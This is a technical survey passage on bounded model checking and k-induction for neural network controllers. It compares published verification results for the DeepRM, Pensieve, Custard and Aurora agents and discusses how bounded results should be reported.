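An episode of fixed length can still be too long to check in full. A requirement on the video streaming system Pensieve applies to finitely many decisions because a video ends. Eliyahu and colleagues checked depths 2 to 8, which correspond to videos of 12 to 36 seconds, and the deepest query took about an hour. A two-hour film has 1,800 four-second chunks, far more than these checks covered.

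For liveness, an UNSAT answer can seem to prove more than it does. The Aurora result up to depth 8 rules out loops within that depth in which the controller never lowers its rate. It does not rule out a run through eight different states in which the controller never lowers its rate, which only a deadline query would detect. If the deadline query is UNSAT, it also proves the liveness property, since a good state that always occurs by a deadline always occurs eventually. In the gap example, the gap falls below 3 metres within three transitions in every run, so "the gap eventually falls below 3 metres" needs no further proof.

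### Depths beyond which nothing new can happen

For systems with finitely many states, a deep enough bounded search can prove requirements, even those on infinite runs. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues call such a depth a completeness threshold, which means that a system with no counterexample up to this length has no counterexample of any length.

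A threshold exists because a shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice. If it did, cutting out the part between the two visits would give a shorter run to the same bad state. With N states, the shortest violation therefore contains at most N states, so UNSAT at depth N proves that no bad state is reachable.

N is usually enormous, so researchers look for smaller thresholds. For safety properties, they can use the diameter, the number of transitions needed to reach the most distant state by the shortest route. These distances only need to be measured from the initial states. For the liveness property that a good state eventually occurs, the threshold is the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state.

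The recurrence diameter can be much larger than the diameter. Suppose a three-bit register can load any value in each step. Every value is one transition away, so the diameter is 1, but a path can visit all eight values before repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is 7. For a 32-bit register of this kind, the diameter is still 1, but the recurrence diameter is more than four billion.

In other systems even the diameter is huge. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) uses a counter to show that a small circuit can have very many states. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states. If it counts up from zero and only its last value triggers a fault, the violation first occurs after 2ⁿ − 1 transitions.

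Clarke and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the threshold can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and solving a query of that size can take time exponential in its size. Standard model checking avoids one of these two exponential increases, so bounded search is in theory the worse way to prove a property. They point out that many systems have much smaller diameters in practice.

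The smallest possible threshold is 0 if the property holds, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest counterexample. Computing it is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds, so methods use an upper bound that depends on the shape of the state graph. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking*, trace the search for small thresholds back to the beginnings of bounded model checking.

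### Continuous states

The argument about repeated states fails when there are infinitely many of them. In the gap example, smaller and smaller gaps keep appearing as the depth grows:

| Limit for the gap | First depth at which the gap can reach it |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 |
| 10 cm | 13 |
| 1 cm | 21 |
| 1 mm | 29 |
| 0.1 mm | 37 |

Each tenfold reduction of the limit takes eight more states. The diameter is infinite because no depth is large enough to include every reachable gap. The recurrence diameter is also infinite because the run 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on never repeats a gap. Each limit in the table has its own threshold, but the engineer learns it only by finding the violation. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) likewise emphasises that whether a bounded proof extends to the entire system depends on the property.

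No algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for every system made up of a neural agent and its environment. Akintunde and colleagues show that such a system can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, even with a deterministic environment and a single initial state. Two real numbers encode the machine's tape to the left and right of its head, and each transition carries out one step of the computation. The system reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts. If an algorithm could compute the threshold for every such system, solving the bounded queries up to that depth would determine whether any given machine halts, and no algorithm can determine that for all machines.

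Real computers have finitely many states, so a threshold does exist, but the bound this gives is too large to use. A simulator that stores the gap in single precision can represent about 1.09 billion values from 0 to 6 metres, so the query could need a billion copies of the network. Aurora's 30 inputs would allow up to 2⁹⁶⁰ combinations.

Some classes of systems have usable thresholds. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) studies models in which each event waits for the latest of several earlier ones, as in a railway timetable. After a start-up phase of k₀ steps, the system settles into a pattern that recurs every c steps. The paper groups the infinitely many states into finitely many classes and shows that checking the resulting finite model to depth k₀ + c is sufficient.

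Even without a completeness threshold for the depth, another part of the query may have one. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) gives a program in which checking arrays of size 2 covers every array size, although the result still holds only for lists up to a certain length. The time saved on arrays can be used to check longer lists.

The gap example can be simplified in a similar way. To prove a lower limit on the gap, it is enough to check the worst case, the run that starts at 4 metres with the obstacle at full speed. Fixing these values does not weaken the result, and it leaves only one run to check, so a depth of several thousand steps is easy to reach. The result still covers only that many steps.

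### The argument that bugs are shallow

Defenders of bounded search, including Akintunde and colleagues, reply that a faulty system usually fails within a few steps. This argument comes from hardware verification, where bounded search has a good record. Biere and colleagues report that it typically outperformed BDD-based tools up to a depth of 60 to 80 clock cycles and that most of the relevant companies adopted it within three years. Clarke and colleagues add that the completeness threshold is irrelevant when an error exists, because the search can stop at the shallowest error.

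Bounded search has found many errors, but we can't tell from this record how many it has missed, because the method doesn't detect errors that occur only beyond the bound.

The evidence from learned agents has the same weakness. Eliyahu and colleagues found violations of six requirements across Aurora, Pensieve and the scheduler DeepRM, all at depth 1 or 2. Each was found at the smallest depth they tested or the smallest at which the query could succeed, since a loop query needs at least two states. Most of these faults show up in one or two decisions, so they don't indicate how soon a fault that builds up over many steps would appear. A search that stops at depth 10 cannot find a fault that takes 20 steps.

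The violation of the property "above 0.01" is an example of such a fault. No single decision is disastrous, but the remaining gap shrinks by a quarter at every step. The depth of the violation also depends on the limit the engineer sets. The same network fails at depth 5 if the limit is 1 metre and at depth 21 if it is 1 centimetre. Late violations also occur in trained networks. The pendulum controller that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined failed only after 50 steps.

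A depth that sounds large may cover very little time. Eighty cycles of a one-gigahertz chip last 80 nanoseconds. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions per second, a run of eight states lasts 0.7 seconds.

The reassurance that a series of UNSAT answers provides depends on how deep the first violations tend to be in faulty agents. If half of these agents fail at depth 1, half of the rest at depth 2, and so on, a search to depth 20 would miss about one faulty agent in a million. If first violations were spread evenly over depths 1 to 100, the same search would miss 80 percent. Without standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, there is little basis for choosing between these assumptions. The shallow-bug argument is a good reason to begin with a bounded search, which takes little computation when it succeeds, but it does not show that an agent with no violations within the bound has none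 beyond it.

### A second query from arbitrary states

K-induction can extend bounded answers to an unbounded proof by adding a query that ignores the initial set. The solver looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere within the bounds, of which only the last is bad. If there are none, and the ordinary bounded query has ruled out violations in the first k − 1 states, no run ever reaches a bad state, because the k states leading up to its first bad one would satisfy the new query. The one-step proof above is the case k = 2. A SAT answer is inconclusive, because the trace may start in a state that no run reaches. This happens with the vehicle whose motor responds one step late, if no action is pending at the start, the obstacle stands still, and the property is "the gap stays above 0.9 metres". The query is SAT for k = 2, because a trace can start at a gap of 2.5 metres with a pending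 advance of 2 metres, which makes the next gap 0.5 metres. No run reaches that starting state, because the vehicle plans such an advance only at a gap of 6 metres and can't get from there to 2.5 metres in one step. The query is also SAT for k = 3, but it is UNSAT for k = 4, and a bounded check of the first three states completes the proof. Amir and colleagues alternate between the two kinds of query in whiRL 2.0, raising k until one of them proves or refutes the property or time runs out. K-induction can serve as a complete method for finite systems, according to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, but with continuous states the new query may be SAT for every k even if the property is true.

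### How to report a bounded result

The word "verified" is too vague to describe an UNSAT answer at depth k. A report should give the depth in both states and transitions, because conventions differ, and the time per step, so that readers can convert the depth into seconds of operation. It should describe the initial set and the assumptions about the environment, and specify whether each simplification adds runs to the model or removes them. It should also list any changes to the network, which for Aurora would include replacing hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs and then retraining.

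Others can repeat the check if they have the solver's name and version, its numerical tolerance and the time limit. Hardware matters mainly when a query times out. Eliyahu and colleagues ran their queries on a single thread of a 2.5-gigahertz processor and note that parallel solving could speed them up. The report should list unfinished depths separately from those with an UNSAT answer.

An engineer who stopped at depth 20 in the gap example could use the following wording. Every sentence would be true, even though the vehicle can violate the property one step later.

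In this model, no run of up to 20 states that starts at a gap of 4 to 6 metres reaches a gap of 0.01 metres or less. A run of 20 states has 19 transitions and lasts 19 seconds at one decision per second. The result does not cover longer runs. The model assumes that the obstacle moves between 0 and 0.5 metres towards the vehicle in each step, that the sensor reports the exact gap, and that the motor carries out every action fully and without delay. The model uses the deployed policy network, without retraining it or replacing its activation functions, but treats its arithmetic as exact. The solver [name, version] returned UNSAT at every depth from 1 to 20, with no numerical tolerance and within the limit of [time] per query.

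## What the published checks found

Four papers from 2019 to 2024 examine overlapping sets of agents, and their results do not always agree. Kazak and colleagues used Verily to check the job scheduler DeepRM, the video streamer Pensieve and the congestion controller Custard. In the whiRL study, Eliyahu and colleagues checked DeepRM and Pensieve again but replaced Custard with Aurora, a newer congestion controller. Amir and colleagues checked the same three agents as the whiRL study with whiRL 2.0, and Yang and colleagues rechecked Aurora in 2024 with their own verifier, Reinfier.

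| Agent | Inputs | Neurons | Network used in the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | Over 2,400 | 20 | Verily: the released network; whiRL: a variant trained to be deterministic |
| Pensieve | 25 | 384 | Verily: the released network; whiRL: a version that always takes the highest output |
| Custard | Not given | Not given | Retrained with ReLU instead of hyperbolic tangent |
| Aurora | 30 | 48 | Retrained with ReLU instead of hyperbolic tangent |

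Verily ran on a laptop, whiRL on a single thread of a server processor, and whiRL 2.0 on a six-core desktop computer, so only large differences between the running times below are meaningful.

### DeepRM

DeepRM manages 10 units of processor capacity and 10 units of memory. At each step it either schedules one of up to five jobs in its queue or waits. In the checks, a small job needs one unit of each resource for one time step, and a large job needs everything for 20 time steps. Verily and whiRL used the same four requirements:

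| Situation | Required action | Verily (k = 2) | whiRL (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the resources in use, five small jobs waiting | Schedule a job | Violated | Unclear |
| All resources free, one large job waiting | Schedule it | Holds | Unclear |
| All resources in use, five small jobs waiting | Wait | Violated | Violated |
| All resources in use, five large jobs waiting | Wait | Violated | Violated |

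Each query took a few seconds, because the situation fixes most of the inputs and every requirement concerns a single decision. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that all of Verily's results amount to ordinary verification of one network evaluation, even though the formula had two states. This is an advantage for the requirement that held. If DeepRM schedules the large job in every state of the kind described, no run of any length can violate the requirement.

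DeepRM receives its resource usage as a kind of picture, and infinitely many input values can represent a processor that is half in use. Kazak and colleagues bounded these values and let the solver choose among them. They found that some values trigger a bad decision, although the differences between values seem to serve only for display. If the running system never produces the values that trigger bad decisions, the traces showing these violations are spurious.

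Two entries are unclear because the whiRL paper contradicts itself about which requirement was proved. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the first requirement held and the other three failed, but their description of the proved requirement matches the second, in which a single large job waits while all resources are free. Verily had proved the second requirement and refuted the first, which suggests that the whiRL paper gives the wrong number.

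whiRL 2.0 points the other way. Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that when the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM's output for scheduling the second job is always larger than its output for waiting, however much of the resources is in use. A network with this property can't wait in the first situation, so the first requirement holds for it. This fits whiRL's number and contradicts Verily's counterexample.

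The most likely explanation is that the networks differ. Verily used the released network, whiRL trained a variant, and Amir and colleagues describe their setup as the one from whiRL. If so, the whiRL paper's number would be right and the description wrong. But Amir and colleagues summarise whiRL's first requirement with all resources free instead of half of them, so their account doesn't settle this.

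For the last two requirements, their proof shows that DeepRM never waits in any state of this kind. A counterexample would show only that one bad state exists, and a designer might dismiss it as a rare exception. Amir and colleagues conclude that training left the network with a bias towards the second job in the queue.

### Pensieve

The requirements for Pensieve differ between the studies more than their short descriptions suggest:

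| Study | Conditions | Requirement | Depth | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Good, one chunk left | Choose the highest resolution | 2 | Violated | 100 minutes |
| Verily | Poor | Choose the lowest resolution | 2 | Violated | 100 minutes |
| whiRL | Good throughout | Don't choose the lowest resolution every time | 2 to 8 | Violated at every depth | Seconds to about an hour |
| whiRL | Poor throughout | Don't choose a higher resolution every time | 2 to 8 | No violation | Seconds to about an hour |
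| whiRL 2.0 | Poor | Don't choose the highest resolution | 1, by k-induction | Proved under assumptions | 20 minutes |

Verily's times are totals for the 160 queries with fixed download times. In 55 of the counterexamples for good conditions, Pensieve chose the lowest resolution when it should have chosen the highest. If each query returned at most one counterexample, this happened in at least a third of the 160 queries. These errors are serious because the client's buffer was quite full and all recent chunks had arrived quickly in high resolution.

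A single poor choice may still do little harm, particularly when only one chunk remains. whiRL's version of the requirement is more informative because it covers a whole short video. At depth 8, the trace describes a 36-second video of nine chunks. The first chunk has already arrived at the default resolution, and Pensieve requests the other eight at the lowest resolution despite a fast connection.

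For poor conditions, whiRL found no violation at any depth from 2 to 8. The results at depths above 2 add information only if each query describes a video of a different length, with the counter of remaining chunks starting at a different value. Otherwise, the result at depth 2 would already rule out longer violations, because any longer run of non-good states begins with two non-good states. Eliyahu and colleagues report that a trace at depth k represents a video of 4(k + 1) seconds, which fits this reading.

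The violation Verily found under poor conditions is compatible with whiRL's result because the two check different requirements. Verily tests a single decision after a full history of slow downloads. In whiRL, a run begins with only one chunk in its history, and a violation requires Pensieve to choose too high a resolution at every step. An agent that occasionally makes this mistake violates Verily's requirement but not whiRL's.

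whiRL 2.0 proves something weaker again. It rules out only the highest of six resolutions, so the second-highest would count as acceptable on a slow connection. The query also fixes the buffer at 4 seconds and gives all eight past downloads the same duration. Within these assumptions the proof has no limit on the length of the video, because no single decision can be bad. There are 111 durations from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, so 20 minutes comes to about 11 seconds for each.

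### Custard

Kazak and colleagues examined whether Custard could get stuck at a low sending rate when it is the only sender on a link. They searched for a state that can be its own successor. In such a state, the sending rate and latency have stayed constant throughout the history, all packets have arrived, and the neural network's output leaves the rate unchanged. The next history is identical to the current one, so the neural network produces the same output again, and most of the link's capacity may stay unused forever.

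The query allowed rates up to 10⁹ megabits per second and latencies up to 100 milliseconds. The solver returned UNSAT after about a minute, meaning it found no counterexample. It also found none when the query let the sending rate and the rate of acknowledged packets differ slightly.

This excludes one failure, a complete standstill. Custard could still alternate between two low rates, which would require a longer loop. It could also keep lowering its rate, which the query would not detect because it only covers states in which the rate stays the same. Kazak and colleagues left larger depths and more complex requirements to future work.

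### Aurora

Aurora has received the most thorough checks, and their results conflict the most. In the table, excellent conditions mean almost constant latency and no lost packets, as defined earlier. Heavy loss means low latency but a sending ratio of at least 2 throughout the history, so at most half of the packets sent arrive.

| Requirement | whiRL | Time for whiRL | whiRL 2.0 | Reinfier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
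| Excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | No violation up to k = 10 | Seconds | Not reported | Proved |
| Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds | Proved at k = 2, in seconds | Violated |
| Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds | Not reported | Violated |
| Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | No violation up to k = 8; timeouts at 9 and 10 | Seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to 6, hours at 7 and 8 | Proved at k = 5, in about 4.5 hours | Violated |

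Three of the four requirements are liveness properties, for which whiRL searches for loops. A loop forces Aurora's window of ten observations to be periodic. With three transitions, for example, it has this form:

(a, b, c, a, b, c, a, b, c, a) → (b, c, a, b, c, a, b, c, a, b) → (c, a, b, c, a, b, c, a, b, c) → back to the start

A loop of one transition requires ten identical observations. In general, a loop of p transitions contains at most p different observations and first appears in whiRL's formula at depth p + 1.

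This structure keeps the queries small. Under excellent conditions, the sending ratio is fixed at 1, so only two numbers per observation can vary, each within a narrow range. These limits probably fix most ReLU phases in advance, which would explain why checking ten copies of the network took only seconds. Under heavy loss, the sending ratio can be any number from 2 upward, so fewer phases are probably fixed in advance, which would explain the much longer times.

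#### What the first two verdicts imply together

The first requirement is very easy to meet, because a state counts as non-good only if Aurora's output is exactly zero. Even a controller that lowered its rate forever under excellent conditions would satisfy it, since it keeps changing the rate.

Aurora seems to satisfy it in this way. At depth 2, whiRL found no history of ten identical excellent observations for which the output is zero. The histories of ten identical excellent observations form a rectangle, with latency gradient on one axis and latency ratio on the other. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so it can't change sign within the rectangle without passing through zero. It must therefore have the same sign throughout the rectangle.

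The counterexample to the second requirement shows which sign the output has. At depth 2, the published formula can only find a loop with ten identical observations, and in this loop Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum. The output is therefore negative in this loop, and hence for every constant excellent history. Barring rounding errors, whiRL's two results together mean that this version of Aurora slows down whenever conditions are steadily excellent, which is a much more serious fault than a single counterexample would suggest.

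#### A proof and a counterexample for the same requirement

Amir and colleagues report the opposite. According to them, whiRL 2.0 proved that Aurora always eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions, "as formulated in" the whiRL study. The proof rests on an UNSAT answer to this query:

∃ x₁, x₂ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ ¬G(x₂)

If no two consecutive states are non-good, Aurora never goes two decisions in a row without raising its rate. But whiRL's counterexample is a non-good state s that can follow itself. Setting x₁ = x₂ = s satisfies the query, so the answer should have been SAT. The two results can't both be right for the same network, transition relation and definition of a good state.

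The definitions agree as far as the papers specify them. In the appendix of the whiRL 2.0 paper, the latency gradient must be between −ε and ε, the latency ratio must be between 1 and 1 + ε, and the sending ratio must be 1. A good state has a positive output. whiRL uses the same conditions with ε = 0.01, but the appendix gives no value.

A smaller ε cannot be the explanation here, although it would normally be a plausible one because the counterexample might lie just outside the smaller region. A history in which all ten observations have a gradient of exactly 0 and both ratios are exactly 1 counts as excellent for every ε. If the output is negative for every constant excellent history, it is also negative for this one.

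The networks may differ. Both have 30 inputs and 48 neurons, but only Amir and colleagues specify the arrangement, a single hidden layer. They also trained several copies of Aurora for another experiment, and retraining can change a network's behaviour considerably. But Eliyahu and colleagues checked their network repeatedly during training and found that it violated this requirement every time, so the difference didn't arise from stopping whiRL's training run a little too early or too late.

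The remaining possibility is an error in one of the studies. Amir and colleagues do not mention the earlier counterexample, and they write that whiRL formulated the requirement but could not verify it. They say the earlier study found a violation of a safety property, that Aurora should never lower its rate under excellent conditions, but this property is not among whiRL's four requirements.

The papers alone don't resolve the conflict, but a simple test could narrow it down. The test is to give each network ten observations with a gradient of 0 and both ratios equal to 1, then check the sign of the output. If the whiRL 2.0 network returns a positive number and the whiRL network a negative one, the networks behave differently and both results may be correct. If the whiRL 2.0 network returns zero or less, its proof is wrong. Both groups have published their code, but until someone runs this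 test, neither result should count as a fact about Aurora in general.

#### The proof for heavy loss

whiRL 2.0's second liveness proof concerns heavy loss. At k = 5 the query is UNSAT, so there are no five consecutive states in which Aurora keeps or raises its rate despite heavy loss. This is stronger than whiRL's result up to depth 8. Any loop without a good state could be repeated until it contained five such states, so the proof excludes loops of every length, including the ones whiRL was still searching for when it timed out. It also gives a deadline, since at least one of any five consecutive decisions under heavy loss has to lower the rate.

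The proof took about 4.5 hours with only five copies of the network, or 240 ReLUs. The loop query at depth 8, with eight copies and 384 ReLUs, also took whiRL hours. One likely reason the shorter query took hours despite its size is that its histories need not be periodic. Five consecutive windows leave up to 42 numbers free, compared with at most 21 for a loop of seven transitions. Dropping the loop condition therefore makes the result more general but the query harder for the same number of states.

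### The recheck with Reinfier

Yang and colleagues used Reinfier to check the same four requirements. Their results match whiRL's on the first three, but they report that Aurora can violate the fourth, which requires it to eventually lower its rate under heavy loss. They say the whiRL team confirmed a mistake after hearing of the result, and they attribute it to an incorrect encoding of the property.

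Reinfier's verdicts appear to contradict both of whiRL 2.0's liveness proofs, but the three tools may not define a violation the same way. whiRL searches for a loop without a good state. The liveness formula that Yang and colleagues print instead requires all the states of a run to be different, which rules out a loop. A violation of that formula is a run of k different states, none of them good, which is closer to a missed deadline than to an endless failure.

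At depth 1, this formula accepts a single non-good state as a violation. Yang and colleagues describe a search that starts at depth 1 and goes deeper. If they used it here, the requirement to lower the rate eventually would fail whenever the requirement to lower it immediately failed. That result would be consistent with both whiRL's failure to find a loop and whiRL 2.0's proof that five non-good states never occur in a row.

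Another of their results supports this explanation. They raised the lower limit on the sending ratio, keeping the upper limit at 100, to find the point at which each heavy-loss requirement begins to hold. That point was 50.11 both for lowering the rate at once and for lowering it eventually. An agent with several decisions in which to react should normally pass under milder conditions than one that must react immediately. One would expect identical values if both queries examined a single decision.

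This remains a conjecture, because Yang and colleagues' table of verdicts gives no depths. It also doesn't explain why whiRL's developers conceded a mistake. Their reported concession is reason enough not to rely on whiRL's verdict for this requirement, and it casts some doubt on whiRL 2.0's proof, which Amir and colleagues say uses the same formulation.

At the tipping point, a sending ratio of 50.11, only about 2 percent of packets arrive. Aurora may fail to slow down if the ratios in the history can range from 2 to 100, and the solver can rule this out only when every ratio lies between 50.11 and 100. The upper limit is then almost exactly twice the lower one. Amir and colleagues had found the same factor in some of their retrained copies, which failed only if the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. whiRL's counterexample at depth 1 also has strongly fluctuating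 loss. All three observations are consistent with a controller that responds correctly to steady loss, however heavy, but can fail when loss fluctuates.

whiRL's counterexample was a borderline case in one respect, because Aurora's output was exactly zero and it merely kept its rate. Reinfier's search shows that the fault goes further. Under heavy loss, the network's output can rise to about 86, so Aurora can speed up substantially when it should slow down.

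### Checks during training

Eliyahu and colleagues tested whether the agents needed more training by using the requirements as an acceptance test while training Aurora for seven episodes and Pensieve for ten. Aurora satisfied two of its four requirements after the first episode, the same two for which whiRL found no violation in the finished network. It never satisfied the other two. In Pensieve, too, the requirement that held at the end already held very early in training.

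In these training runs, more training did not remove the faults. Eliyahu and colleagues again suspect the reward is the cause, because in both agents it penalises some failures so heavily that the agent learns to avoid them almost immediately but never learns to avoid others. But the test covers only one training run per agent, and part of the evidence for Aurora is the heavy-loss verdict that Yang and colleagues dispute.

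Yang and colleagues developed this idea into a training method, Reintrainer. After several rounds of training, it uses Reinfier to check whether the agent meets its requirements. If the agent fails one, Reintrainer measures how far that requirement's limit would have to move for the agent to satisfy it. It then adjusts the reward to penalize larger violations more, and training continues until all requirements hold.

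They compared Reintrainer with ordinary training on six control tasks, one of them with two network sizes. The rewards are averages over 100 test episodes:

| Task | Requirement | Reward, ordinary training | Requirement met | Reward, Reintrainer | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Don't accelerate left when moving right at high speed | −103.82 | No | −101.92 | Yes |
| Cart with pole | Push right when the pole tilts far right near the left edge | 500.00 | No | 500.00 | Yes |
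| Pendulum | Use little force near the upright position | −142.90 | Yes | −132.88 | Yes |
| Nonlinear system B1 | Eventually reach the target | −122.00 | Yes | −119.14 | Yes |
| Nonlinear system B2 | Eventually reach the target | −20.85 | Yes | −20.77 | Yes |
| Cart with rotating arm, smaller network | Stay in the safe region | −50.00 | No | −50.00 | Yes |
| Cart with rotating arm, larger network | Stay in the safe region | −50.00 | No | −50.00 | Yes |

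Both agents for the cart with the pole scored exactly 500 in every test episode, so their rewards don't distinguish them. But only one can push the cart the wrong way in a situation the requirement covers. The two versions of the cart with a rotating arm show the same pattern.

Training takes longer with Reintrainer because of the extra work. Training the cart with the pole took 192 seconds with Reintrainer and 60 seconds without. For the cart with a rotating arm, the time rose about fifteenfold, to 491 seconds for the smaller network and 751 for the larger. For system B1, the difference was only 4 seconds.

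The first three requirements in the table concern a single decision, so verifying them needs no unrolling. The other three involve reaching a target and staying in a safe region, which depend on how the system develops over many steps. Newer tools can check such control problems over much longer runs than whiRL did. CLIPPER, for example, completed proofs over 50 steps, but for systems with at most six state variables and environments whose equations are known. Aurora has 30 inputs and operates on the Internet, which the checks above represent only by a shifting window and a few bounds.
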